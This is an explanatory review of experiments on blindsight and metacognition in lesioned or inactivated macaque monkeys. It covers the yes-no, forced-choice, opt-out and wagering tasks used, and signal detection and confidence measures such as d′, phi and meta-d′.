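# Dissociations between performance and confidence reports in lesioned or inactivated monkeys

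## How a monkey can report confidence, and how the report is scored

A dissociation between performance and confidence occurs when a subject's answers stay accurate but its reports about those answers become unreliable, or the reverse. Performance is how accurately the subject answers a question about a stimulus, such as what it was, where it was, or whether the subject had seen it before. A confidence report is a response that tracks how likely the subject's own answer is to be right. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have looked for such dissociations in macaque monkeys by removing or silencing parts of the brain, and they have argued about the results for nearly as long. Much of the argument concerns the tests used in place of verbal reports, since monkeys cannot say how sure they are.

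Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested a monkey known as T after surgery to remove the visual cortex on the left side of her brain, which affects sight in the right half of the visual field. A small spot of light appeared at one of two places in that half, and she earned juice by looking at it. She picked the correct place on 93.8% of trials. The rules then changed so that no spot appeared on most trials, and she earned juice on those trials by keeping her eyes still. When the same spot did appear, she looked at it on only 50.6% of trials, and on roughly half she behaved as if the screen were empty.

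T could find the light nearly every time, but half the time she also responded that there was no light. She may have located it without seeing it, or she may have seen it faintly and become cautious about reporting it. Researchers in this field spend much of their effort distinguishing these two explanations.

Three parts of the brain matter here. The tissue T lost is primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual signals. The pulvinar is a large nucleus of the thalamus, connected to many visual, parietal and frontal areas. Prefrontal cortex lies at the front of the brain, and several groups have tested whether monkeys need parts of it to judge their own memories. Losing V1 does not cut off vision altogether, because the retina projects to ten targets. According to *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996), the pathways that bypass V1 contain five times as many fibres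 as the auditory nerve.

### Saying no, declining and betting

T's first test was a forced-choice task, in which a target is always present and the subject must indicate where (or which) it is. Her second was a yes-no task, in which the target may be absent. She looked at a spot to answer yes or held her gaze for 700 milliseconds to answer no, and earned juice for either answer when it was correct. In an earlier experiment that Weiskrantz describes, monkeys had a separate panel to press when there was no light. Neither version requires the animal to report its experience. Yoshida and Isa point out that, for a monkey, the task is an economic decision about juice. It can measure how well the animal tells a target from an empty screen and how readily it answers yes. Strictly speaking, it does not measure confidence, since the animal never has to judge whether an answer was right. Yoshida and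 Isa concede that proving a lack of confidence would take a separate confidence judgement.

An opt-out task comes closer to a confidence report. Robert Hampton, of the US National Institute of Mental Health, briefly showed rhesus monkeys an image and then let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. Times Higher Education reported that declining the test brought a small guaranteed reward, a correct answer brought a favourite reward, and a wrong answer brought nothing. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers the image should take the tests it would pass and decline the rest.

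*Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes a visual version with moving dots. The monkey judges whether the dots drift left or right. On a random half of trials, a third target appears during the delay before the answer, and choosing it yields a small, certain drop of juice. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, that drop was about 55% of the juice for a correct answer, and a wrong answer was followed by a five-second wait. Ignoring the wait, the sure drop is the better choice when the monkey's chance of being right is below 55%, which is just above the 50% expected from guessing. The wait raises this threshold somewhat.

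The sure target is offered on only half the trials because a monkey might decline simply when the dots look hard, without any access to how its own judgement went. A monkey doing that should be no more accurate, for dots of a given difficulty, after turning the sure target down than when it never had the offer. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that two monkeys were more accurate when they had waived the sure target, which is decent evidence that they were judging the particular trial.

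The weakness of the opt-out is that a declined trial has no answer on it, so nobody can check whether the monkey would have been right. A rise in declining could also mean only that the animal has come to prefer sure things. (The names are a nuisance. Papers on the dots task often call it post-decision wagering, because the sure target comes up after the dots have gone, while *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task* has yet another label for it in its title.)

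In a true post-decision wager, the monkey answers first and then bets high or low before learning whether it was right. Typically a high bet wins a lot after a right answer and nothing after a wrong one, while a low bet wins a little either way. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, used this to study metamemory, the ability to judge one's own memory. Their monkeys saw a list of four pictures. At the test they had to choose a picture if it came from the list, or a "not seen" symbol if it did not, and then place the bet. Every trial therefore has both an answer and a bet, which the scoring methods below need.

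A monkey could still base its bet on something other than its memory, such as how long it had just taken to answer. Miyamoto and colleagues checked for this and found that wrong answers took longer than right ones. But among right answers, the monkeys took about as long before high bets as before low bets, and the same was true among wrong answers.

The monkeys in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* did not place bets. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) had only answers and response times, so they split each monkey's trials at its median response time and counted the faster half as confident. They call this a rough proxy, and it may be very rough, since speed and betting did not go together in Miyamoto and colleagues' monkeys.

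Time is a better measure of confidence when the monkey has to wait for a possible reward. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, the monkey kept pressing the picture it had chosen and received water only if the choice was correct and it held on long enough. The required wait varied unpredictably between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds. On about a fifth of correct trials, the water came only after the monkey let go, so these trials show how long it was prepared to wait. The waiting time serves as a graded bet, whereas most tasks allow only a high or low one. *A computational framework for the study of confidence* argues that graded bets placed after the decision are the best measure of confidence available in animals.

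### Removing tissue and silencing it

A lesion is permanent, and the animal has time to adapt to it. Just after T's operation, her accuracy on a forced-choice task fell nearly to chance, but it then climbed back above 90% and stabilized after about eight weeks. Yoshida and Isa compared the two tasks 16 to 18 months after the surgery, so T had had more than a year to adapt to the loss of part of V1. She could serve as her own control because the other half of her visual field was intact. This isn't possible with lesions that affect the whole animal, so Kwok and colleagues had to compare two groups of three monkeys, each group with a different prefrontal lesion, with seven unoperated monkeys. In groups that small, ordinary differences between individuals can look like an effect of the surgery.

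Inactivation silences a region temporarily, usually by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA. The experimenter tests the same monkey before and after the injection and subtracts one score from the other, as Miyamoto and colleagues did. This avoids differences between animals and the months of recovery that follow a lesion, though it does not rule out adaptation. Saline injections at the same sites show whether the procedure alone has an effect. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that using light to silence neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive visual area, affected choices and confidence only transiently.

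### How caution can look like blindness

Signal detection theory separates what an observer can detect from what it is willing to report. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence for a target, which varies around a low average on empty trials and a higher one on target trials. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off, the criterion. A high criterion produces few false alarms and many misses. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013) point out in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* that on many trials where a cautious observer says no, there is still some evidence of the target below the cut-off, and the observer can use it to answer a forced-choice question.

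Two numbers from the yes-no task are enough to work out both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of target trials on which the observer says yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of empty trials on which it says yes. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The criterion, measured from the average of the empty trials, is −z(F).

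Forced choice needs a different formula because the observer has two places to compare. It picks the place with more evidence, and it is right when the target's place beats the empty one. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has an average of d′, but it carries the noise of both, so its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1. That gives

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A monkey that is 90% correct in forced choice has a d′ of 1.41 × 1.28, or about 1.8. In a yes-no task with the same stimulus and a criterion midway between the two averages, it would have 82% hits and 18% false alarms. If it became more cautious and had only 50% hits, with the same d′, z(F) would be −1.8 because z(0.5) is 0, and its false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%. It would then say no to half the targets in the yes-no task, although its sensitivity would still be high enough for 90% correct in forced choice.

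If the same monkey had 50% hits and 20% false alarms, its yes-no d′ would be 0.84, less than half its forced-choice d′, and caution could not explain the difference. The hit rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. For T, the forced-choice score implies a d′ of about 2.2, so caution alone would explain her 50.6% hit rate only if she had false alarms on about 1.5% of empty trials.

Some caution can also get a monkey more reward. In the test that gave T's hit rate, only 30% of the trials had a target. With equal rewards for a correct yes and a correct no, a monkey with a d′ of 1.8 gets the most juice by setting its criterion fairly high, at about 67% hits and 8% false alarms. An animal with a damaged visual field may have another reason to be cautious. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that patients who still see normally in the rest of the field may dismiss a degraded impression because it compares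 so badly with normal sight.

In their own experiments, caution produced a false dissociation. They used magnetic pulses to disturb vision in healthy volunteers, who then reported seeing nothing on trials where they could still answer a forced-choice question better than chance. This looked like blindsight, the condition in which people with V1 damage respond correctly to things they deny seeing. But in all three experiments, sensitivity scores did not really differ between the yes-no and forced-choice tasks.

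The formulas assume that evidence is equally noisy with and without a target. When it isn't, d′ changes with the criterion, so one pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to measure sensitivity. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied the share of target trials from block to block, which shifted the monkeys' criterion, and fitted a curve through all the resulting pairs. From the curve they computed Da, a related measure that allows for unequal noise.

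### Scoring the bets

Bets need a second round of the same reasoning. The question is now how well the animal separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, which is its metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table with four cells: right or wrong, high bet or low. The simplest score is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between being right (1 or 0) and betting high (1 or 0). With the four counts, it is

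phi = (right/high × wrong/low − right/low × wrong/high) ÷ √(right × wrong × high × low)

where the terms under the root are the totals. Here is an invented monkey over 100 trials, before an intervention and after two different ones.

| | Before | After, bets unrelated to accuracy | After, cautious bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high bet | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Right, low bet | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Wrong, high bet | 5 | 13 | 2 |
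| Wrong, low bet | 15 | 7 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| High bets | 65% | 65% | 42% |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0 | 0.32 |

In the middle column, the monkey is as accurate as before and bets high just as often. But it bets high on 65% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so its bets give no information about whether an answer is right, and phi is zero. An experimenter who counted only high bets would miss the change.

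In the last column the monkey bets high much less often, and phi has dropped by about a quarter. One way to check whether the monkey has lost some of its insight is to treat the bets like yes-no answers, with high bets on right answers as hits and high bets on wrong answers as false alarms. Fleming and Lau call the resulting score type 2 d′. It is z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 1.35 before and z(0.5) − z(0.1) = 1.28 after. If it had stayed at 1.35 while the monkey became this cautious, phi would still have fallen to 0.33, so by this measure nearly the whole drop in phi comes from caution.

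"Confidence fell" can therefore describe two different changes. The animal may have raised its criterion for betting high, or it may have lost the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A raised criterion may still be an interesting result, since Fleming and Lau think the overall level of confidence may be a better guide to awareness than metacognitive sensitivity is. But the two changes support different claims about what the silenced region does, and we can't tell from a lower phi which one took place.

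Type 2 d′ wrongly assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau prefer meta-d′, which is based on an ideal bettor, an observer that decides between two alternatives and bets high whenever the evidence it used to decide is strong enough. If this observer is right on 80 of 100 trials and bets high on 65, it will place about 58 of those bets on right answers and 7 on wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal bettor would need to produce the real animal's bets. Dividing it by the animal's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the bets use all the evidence that the answers used, and a ratio of 0.7 means they use only 70% of it.

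The invented monkey, with 60 and 5, starts out slightly better than ideal, which can happen when an animal gets more evidence after it has answered. Its meta-d′ is about 2.2 before intervention and 1.9 after the intervention that makes it cautious. Even with a table this simple, the conclusion can depend on the measure. By meta-d′, caution explains most of the fall in phi, perhaps two thirds, and a modest loss of sensitivity explains the rest.

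Confidence scores also depend on performance. If an animal answers at chance, its right answers are lucky guesses that no bettor could pick out, so any intervention that makes the task harder will lower the confidence scores too. If the ideal bettor's accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and it makes the same number of high bets, its phi falls from 0.32 to 0.21, although its insight has not changed. *The future of metacognition research* lists this among the faults of phi, along with its sensitivity to caution. This is why experimenters put so much weight on showing that accuracy did not change.

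Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including phi and meta-d′, on six large sets of real human data. The measures depended only weakly on how freely people used high ratings, so caution seems a somewhat less serious problem than the invented table suggests. However, a drug or a lesion might shift an animal's betting more than rating habits vary between people. Many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and none was free of faults.

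Rahnev also checked how many trials the measures need by altering a few confidence ratings, lowering them on right answers and raising them on wrong ones. With 400 trials, altering 2% of the ratings moved the average measure by about one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. With 50 trials, the shift was a third of that and would be easy to miss. Kwok and colleagues averaged 271 trials per monkey in one task and 210 in the other.

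## Blindsight in monkeys up to 2002

T's tests belong to a line of work that began with an apparent difference between species. Monkeys that had lost V1 could still use their eyes to some extent, while people with similar damage said they were blind.

According to *Roots of blindsight* (2004), evidence in the late nineteenth century suggested that people without V1 had no vision, and that even monkeys probably had none. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers began to realize that monkeys with no V1 on either side kept some spatial and pattern vision. For his doctorate, Alan Cowey then measured the blind areas of monkeys with less extensive damage and found that the blindness was not absolute. Sensitivity was lowest at the centre of the affected area. Over several months of testing, sensitivity improved and the area shrank, but only if the monkeys kept practising.

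The best-known of these animals was a rhesus monkey called Helen. Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, followed her for eight years after an operation that removed almost all of her V1 (also called striate cortex). She learned to find her way around and to tell objects apart by size and brightness, but she could not recognise food or faces by sight. Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal" vision, which is used to inspect and identify things, but had kept "ambient" vision, which is used for getting about, though she made no use of it at first.

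For a time, scientists attributed the difference between monkeys and human patients to evolution. On this view, functions that older parts of the brain still perform in monkeys had moved into the cortex in humans, so a person without V1 could not rely on those older parts. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Cowey calls this a reasonable belief at the time.

It became much less reasonable in 1973 and 1974, when two groups gave patients the kind of test that monkeys had been taking. One patient, D.B., had damage to the right V1 and reported seeing nothing in the left half of the visual field, but was often correct when forced to choose between two answers. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, lists some of the things D.B. could tell apart, including X's and O's and lines at different angles. Such patients insisted they were only guessing.

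Another patient, G.Y., is the most studied. A road accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all of G.Y.'s left V1, and G.Y. recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet Weiskrantz found that G.Y. could follow a moving target with one hand, along straight and curved paths, anywhere in the blind half of the field. In another experiment, G.Y. used two keys to report which way a spot had moved and two others to report whether there had been any experience of it, however slight. When the spot moved slowly, G.Y. reported no experience but still got the direction right on most trials. Faster spots produced a kind of awareness, which G.Y. described as knowing that something had moved, and which way, without seeing it.

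Most patients with V1 damage have shown no blindsight when tested, and some critics suspected that those who did had small islands of V1 left. That may be true of certain patients, but it can't explain blindsight in the monkeys, because anatomists had confirmed that the removal was complete in some of them.

Patients performed similarly to monkeys on the forced-choice tests used in the animal experiments. In such a test, a monkey that guessed as D.B. did, with no impression of a light, could score as well as one that saw the light clearly. The evidence that patients were blind came from their answers to a yes-no question, and nobody had yet given monkeys a test of that kind. Cowey describes the yes-no task as the missing piece, because without it nobody could be sure that work on monkeys was work on blindsight.

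### Monkeys that looked only when prompted

Tirin Moore and colleagues came close to such a test in 1995. They studied two monkeys with V1 damage on one side. Each trial began with the monkey looking at a central fixation point. A target then appeared to one side, and the monkey had to make a saccade (a quick jump of the eyes) to it. The monkeys made saccades to targets in the blind half of their visual field when the fixation point went out as the target appeared, but not when the point stayed on, which left them with no other cue that a target had appeared.

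Leaving the fixation point on makes the task resemble perimetry, the clinical test in which a patient stares at a central mark and reports each light that appears. Turning it off prompts the monkey to respond, a bit like an experimenter telling a patient to guess. The parallel with patients is good, but the monkeys' "no" was only a failure to look. An animal may keep its eyes still because it sees nothing, is unsure, is slow, or is still occupied with the fixation point.

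A more recent experiment shows how much the prompt alone can affect movement. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, used the same contrast with two monkeys, three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. They put targets at 81 places, up to 35 degrees from the centre of gaze. When the fixation point stayed on, a fifth of the trials had no target, and the monkeys seldom made any movement towards targets in the blind half. When the point went out, they moved much more readily, but most of the extra movements were late, started in the wrong direction, or took several steps to reach their end. Many of them were biased towards the blind area wherever the target was, and the same bias appeared on trials with no target. Only a minority of the late movements headed for the target.

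At that early stage, then, the prompt mostly made the monkeys more willing to move. They also had less reason to hold back, because every trial on which the point went out had a target. Moore's monkeys had had longer to recover and could find the targets, so willingness alone doesn't explain their result. But we can't infer from it what a monkey that stayed still had noticed.

### Cowey and Stoerig's second answer

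Cowey and Petra Stoerig, a German neurobiologist who had studied colour vision in patients with blindsight, gave their monkeys a separate response for "no light". They published the first experiment in 1995. Each of the three monkeys lacked V1 on only one side, so it served as its own control, as T had.

Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, describes the two tasks. In the localization task, the monkey started a trial by pressing a square in the middle of a touchscreen. A light then came on briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. Normal monkeys learned this quickly. Monkeys with the lesion also touched the correct corner more than 90% of the time when the light fell in the blind half.

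The appropriate chance level here is 50% rather than 25%, because two of the four corners lay in the good half. A monkey that saw no light in either of those could work out that it must be in one of the other two and guess between them. A score above 90% therefore means that the monkeys had good information about where the light was.

In the second task, the monkey earned a reward for touching the light's position, or for touching a separate patch of the screen on trials with no light. The patch was a white square with a permanent outline on the monkey's good side, where the animal could always see it. According to Weiskrantz, Cowey and Stoerig taught the monkeys to distinguish light from no light only in the good half of the field. Once the monkeys knew the rule, they were occasionally shown lights in the blind half, without having been taught how to classify them.

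All three monkeys with V1 damage had found lights in the blind half of their visual field nearly every time in the first task, but in the second they consistently responded to these lights by touching the white square, as they did on blank trials. Monkeys with an intact V1 touched the light wherever it appeared and used the square only for blanks.

Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had blindsight and not merely degraded vision. They reasoned that if losing V1 only made lights look fainter, a bright enough light should still be visible, and a monkey that could point to it should also classify it as a light. These monkeys could point to the lights but classified them as blanks.

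The argument depends on the lights having been bright enough, and Cowey and Stoerig (1997) provided evidence that they were in *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight*. They varied the brightness of the target in the localization task to find each monkey's threshold in both halves of the visual field. Sensitivity in the blind half was lower by 0.3 to 1.5 log units, so a light there had to be between 2 and about 32 times as bright to reach threshold. This range is wide, given that all three monkeys had the same operation. Above threshold, the monkeys located the lights almost perfectly.

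In one of the two classification tests that followed, the monkeys had to respond differently to one light and to two. When one light of a pair fell in the blind half, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as though there were only a single light on the good side. This is the weaker of the two results because the third monkey did not do so consistently. Competition for attention could also explain it. People with damage to other parts of the brain, especially the parietal lobe, can often see a single light on their bad side but lose it when a second one appears on the good side, because the two lights compete for attention.

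The other test repeated the design with blank trials, and no second light competed with the first. All three monkeys responded to a light in the blind half as if the trial were blank, although the light was above the threshold that Cowey and Stoerig had measured there. A simple loss of brightness does not predict this, because it would make the monkeys miss weak lights and report strong ones.

Cowey thought that the result was about as clear as it could be, and that it removed a long-standing paradox. It also made an older anatomical finding more useful for understanding patients. Anatomists had known for decades that removing V1 in monkeys leads to the death of the retinal cells that compare colours. If monkeys have the same condition as patients, this cell loss helps to explain why patients with blindsight find some stimuli much easier than others, and which pathways their surviving vision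 uses.

### What the touch amounted to

To answer "nothing there", Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys touched an outlined patch of the screen, which they had learned to do because it earned them a reward on blank trials. The touch showed clearly that they had made a choice. This is an advantage over Moore's design and the later test of T, in which the negative answer was not moving. Yoshida and Isa had to check T's response times to make sure that her misses weren't just failures to decide in time.

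The monkeys chose between two learned responses, one for trials like the lights in training and one for trials like the blanks. All the lights in training had been in the good half. The experiments therefore show that a light in the blind half was, to the monkey, more like a blank than like a normal light. This would be true if the monkey had no impression of the light, or if it noticed something so unlike an ordinary light that it grouped it with the blanks. G.Y. is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because a person who knows that something moved but denies seeing it might well touch the square for "no light" too.

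The same three monkeys were later tested, with a similar result, in *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (a hemianope is blind in one half of the field). The targets were high-contrast striped patches that the monkeys could easily locate. With rare exceptions they still touched the area for blanks, even when the target moved, but they took longer than on truly blank trials. Their movement was otherwise the same, so the target had evidently registered somewhere and slowed the response. The study concludes that the monkeys knew something had happened but did not perceive it as a light. The claim that they knew seems to go a little beyond the data, since a signal can slow a response without the animal knowing anything about it. In 1998 Cowey, Stoerig and a colleague had already found that a stimulus in the blind half markedly delayed the monkey's response to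 a target shown in the good half a few hundred milliseconds later. The same delay occurred in patients, who had not seen the first stimulus.

Allen-Hermanson finds the original result puzzling for another reason. Touching the correct corner still earned a reward in the second task, and the monkeys could find that corner more than 90% of the time, yet they gave up the reward. Allen-Hermanson conjectures that a failed attempt to see the light consciously somehow suppresses blindsight, and notes that patients also need coaxing before they will guess.

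The rewards suggest a simpler answer. Suppose that when the monkey sees nothing in its good field, a light in the blind field and a blank are equally likely. A monkey that always touches the square is right on 50% of these trials. A monkey that always touches the corner where it guesses the light was is right on 90% of the lights and none of the blanks, or 45% of the trials. The square has a larger advantage if lights in the blind field are rarer, as they were in the early experiments. With one light in ten, a monkey is right on 90% of the trials if it always touches the square and 9% if it always guesses a corner. So a monkey that cannot tell its blind-field lights from blanks loses nothing by ignoring them, and its blindsight need not be suppressed for it to choose the square.

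A monkey with enough information to pick the right corner would normally have enough to notice the light, and would report most of the lights unless it was unusually cautious. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys reported far fewer. Either the information that guided their hands was unavailable for detecting the light, which is what blindsight is supposed to be, or they were extremely cautious about touching a corner on the affected side. The 1995 design did not test the second possibility. Kelly and Mole's *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys* (2006) also raised the possibility that the two tasks differed in what the monkeys were likely to notice.

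To find out what the monkeys' touch meant, Stoerig, Zontanou and Cowey put four men with cortical blindness and one monkey through the same procedure in *Aware or unaware* (2002). The men showed a dissociation similar to the monkeys'. They could locate targets in the blind field, yet gave the "no stimulus" response when the task offered it. Unlike a monkey, a man can also be asked what he saw. If he says he saw nothing, that is some reason to interpret the monkey's touch in the same way.

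The argument that these monkeys have blindsight rests on an analogy with human patients. The analogy is fairly strong, since the damage, the task and the pattern of answers all match, but it depends on the patients' reports being accurate. Phillips argues that the patients do see something, poorly and strangely, and are too cautious to call it seeing. If so, the monkeys may be doing the same. The laboratories that now produce such animals haven't settled the question. *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* reports that the monkeys' visual responses look very similar to those of patients, but lists as a major concern whether their awareness is equally impaired.

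## Retesting the blindsight monkeys, 2006 to 2021

Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys could point to lights in one task but classified the same lights as blanks in another. This counts as blindsight only if the monkeys were equally unaware of the lights in both tasks. In 2006 the philosophers Kelly and Mole objected that nobody had shown this. The monkeys might have seen the lights consciously while pointing, then failed to notice them when the task became more complicated.

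People also miss conspicuous things in this way. In a well-known experiment, many viewers closely following a ball game did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

Kelly and Mole's explanation is based on working memory, which holds what a subject needs for the task at hand. As Allen-Hermanson summarises the argument, a task that uses more working memory narrows attention, making the subject less likely to notice things off to the side. In Cowey and Stoerig's pointing task, the monkeys only had to touch whatever flashed. In the other task, they also had to touch the white square if nothing flashed. This longer rule might have narrowed their attention to the good side, so that they overlooked lights on the damaged side.

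Kelly and Mole were also suspicious because, in the early experiments, lights seldom appeared in the blind half and the white square was always on the good side, which gave the monkeys reasons to attend to the good side. But they accepted that later experiments had dealt with these problems, so the argument then depended on memory.

The evidence about memory could support either side. In one experiment they cite, people reading names were more distracted by faces when they also had to remember a hard series of numbers. The numbers presumably used up memory that would otherwise have kept attention on the names. An extra rule could affect a monkey in the same way, making it more likely to notice a light at the side.

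Allen-Hermanson accepted that the original design did not rule out the objection, but thought the explanation unlikely on anatomical grounds. Spatial attention depends heavily on the parietal lobe, and the monkeys' damage was in V1. Some people with parietal damage have "sticky" attention, which means they recognise single objects but cannot shift quickly from one to the next, and they cannot point to the things they recognise. The monkeys had roughly the opposite problem. They could point to a light on the damaged side but could not recognise fruit or a model snake there, even when they seemed to be attending to that side, and even though a snake should be especially likely to catch a monkey's attention.

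This is a good argument against the idea that the operation damaged the monkeys' attention, but Kelly and Mole don't need that idea. It would be enough for them if losing V1 weakened the signal from the light and a monkey busy with a harder task then overlooked it.

Allen-Hermanson also proposed an experiment in which the monkey would report with one touch both whether a shape had flashed and which shape it was. Before surgery, it would learn to touch a green square if a shape had flashed and a red square if nothing had, and then to touch one part of the green square for an X and another part for an O. The red square would have the same two parts, but the monkey would get no training in choosing between them. After surgery, an X would flash in the blind half of its visual field. A monkey that had overlooked the X should touch either part of the red square at random. If it chose the X part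 of the red square, it would be identifying the shape while reporting that there was none.

The design is clever, but it relies on the monkey applying the distinction between X and O to a square where making that distinction had never earned it a reward. If the monkey chose at random, we would not know whether it had missed the shape or had not thought to use the red square in that way.

### Matching the two tasks

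Yoshida and Isa took a simpler approach in 2015. They made the two tasks as similar as they could and ran both in the same session. They had several complaints about the original comparison:

- The white square was on the screen only in the task that offered a "no light" response. The same laboratory had found that monkeys with V1 damage, when watching film clips, almost always look first at something conspicuous on their good side. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys might have touched the square because it was the thing they could see.
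- The two tasks took place several months apart, so the monkeys could have changed how they used their remaining vision.
- The number of possible target positions differed between the tasks, which could have affected the monkeys' bias.
- Nobody had tried faint lights in the good half. People with normal sight can also do better at forced choice than at detection when they can barely see the target.
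- Cowey and Stoerig did not measure bias, so the monkeys might just have been very cautious.

The new subjects were T and a male, A. Both lacked the left V1, and both had scored above 95% on each task before surgery. In both tasks the monkey looked at a central point, which went out after 0.4 to 1 second. On trials with a spot, the spot appeared at that moment, 10 degrees to one side and either above or below the horizontal. The display on those trials was therefore the same in both tasks.

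Yoshida and Isa tested the two halves of the visual field in separate blocks. They also tested faint spots in the good half, with a contrast of 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.7 for the ordinary spots.

| Spot | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Hits in yes-no | Hits expected from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, good half | T | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| | A | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
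| Faint, good half | T | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| | A | 91.2% | 83.9% | 82.4% |
| Bright, affected half | T | 93.8% | 50.6% | 87.6% |
| | A | 92.4% | 58.3% | 84.8% |

The last column uses a simple correction for guessing. Suppose a monkey is right on 90% of forced-choice trials. It may have detected the spot on 80% of them and guessed on the other 20%, getting half of those right. It should then report the spot on 80% of the yes-no trials that have one.

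Both monkeys reported about as many faint spots in the good half as this predicts. In the affected half, their hit rates were 37 and 26.5 percentage points below the prediction. T's hit rate there comes from only 81 trials, but even the top of its 95% interval, 61.7%, is far below the predicted rate.

T was worse at locating faint spots in the good half of her visual field than bright ones in the affected half, yet she reported the faint ones more often. If she had simply been cautious about anything hard to see, she should have reported the faint spots less often.

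Light scattered inside the eye can produce false blindsight, because some of it may land on a part of the retina that still serves normal vision. Yoshida and Isa had ruled this out earlier by showing targets in the natural blind spot of the unaffected half of the visual field. The monkeys could have found these targets only by stray light, and they failed to find them.

### Separating caution from poor detection

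The correction for guessing treats a spot as either detected or missed and, unlike the signal detection model, makes no allowance for caution. T and A could still have been cautious only about the affected half. To test this, Yoshida and Isa varied how often a spot appeared, in blocks of more than 100 trials. Both monkeys looked more readily when spots were common, so each frequency gave a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

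Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each of these pairs gives a curve. It runs from 0% for both rates, when the monkey never looks, to 100% for both, when it always looks. A monkey that cannot tell a spot from an empty screen stays on the straight line between these ends, where the two rates are equal. The better it can tell them apart, the further its curve rises above the line.

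In the simplest case, with equal noise on both kinds of trial, a monkey with a d′ of 2 has a hit rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, 84% at 16%, and 98% at 50%. With a d′ of 1, the hit rates at the same false-alarm rates are only 16%, 50% and 84%. Becoming more cautious lowers a monkey's hit and false-alarm rates together but doesn't change its d′.

In the affected half of the visual field, both monkeys' yes-no curves were lower than their forced-choice scores predicted, even after Yoshida and Isa allowed for unequal noise and the advantage of comparing two places in forced choice. The gap was about 13 times its standard error in monkey T (6,043 trials) and 9 times in monkey A (4,452 trials). With faint spots in the good half, they found no significant gap in either monkey.

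The faint spots are an important control because the yes-no task might be harder for reasons unrelated to V1. For example, the monkey has to watch two places and remember a longer rule. These demands were also present when the spots were faint, but sensitivity was then about the same in the two tasks.

Yoshida and Isa also measured the monkeys' bias at the point where half the trials had a spot. The best policy in that case is to look whenever the evidence makes a spot more likely than an empty screen. With faint spots in the good half, neither monkey departed significantly from this policy. In the affected half, both looked too readily, moving their eyes even when the evidence favoured an empty screen by a little over two to one. This bias was the same size in both animals, though in monkey A it fell just short of statistical significance.

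The monkeys were biased towards "yes", whereas simple caution would have biased them towards "no". Despite this bias, they missed around half the spots in tests where keeping still was often the better choice, because only 30% of trials had a spot.

The reason for the bias is less clear. The laboratory had earlier estimated from the same monkeys' reaction times that they needed less evidence before looking towards the affected half than towards the good half. Yoshida and Isa also suggest that the way the monkeys responded could have caused the bias, since they answered "yes" by making a movement and "no" by not making one.

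The patient G.Y. had the opposite bias, tending to say "no", which Ko and Lau attribute to impaired metacognition. The bias disappeared when experimenters asked G.Y. to guess if unsure. Yoshida and Isa argue that a patient's "no" is a report about experience, whereas a monkey chooses whichever response will earn juice. That may well explain the difference, but it also weakens the analogy between monkeys and patients, because if the monkey's "no" isn't a report about experience, it can't by itself show that the monkey had none.

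Practice may also explain part of the gap. After surgery, the monkeys regained the ability to locate spots in the affected half through training on the forced-choice task. When Yoshida and Isa reintroduced the yes-no task, they first used spots in the good half only, so the monkeys began the critical test with much more practice at locating spots in the affected half than at detecting them there. They then did thousands of yes-no trials, with juice for correct answers. This should have reduced any such disadvantage, but the design doesn't rule it out.

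### Could the monkeys attend to the affected side?

These results make Kelly and Mole's objection much harder to sustain. A longer rule did not produce a gap for faint spots in the good half, so to explain the results it would have to affect only vision in the damaged half. The monkeys also had little reason to attend elsewhere, because every spot in those blocks appeared in the damaged half.

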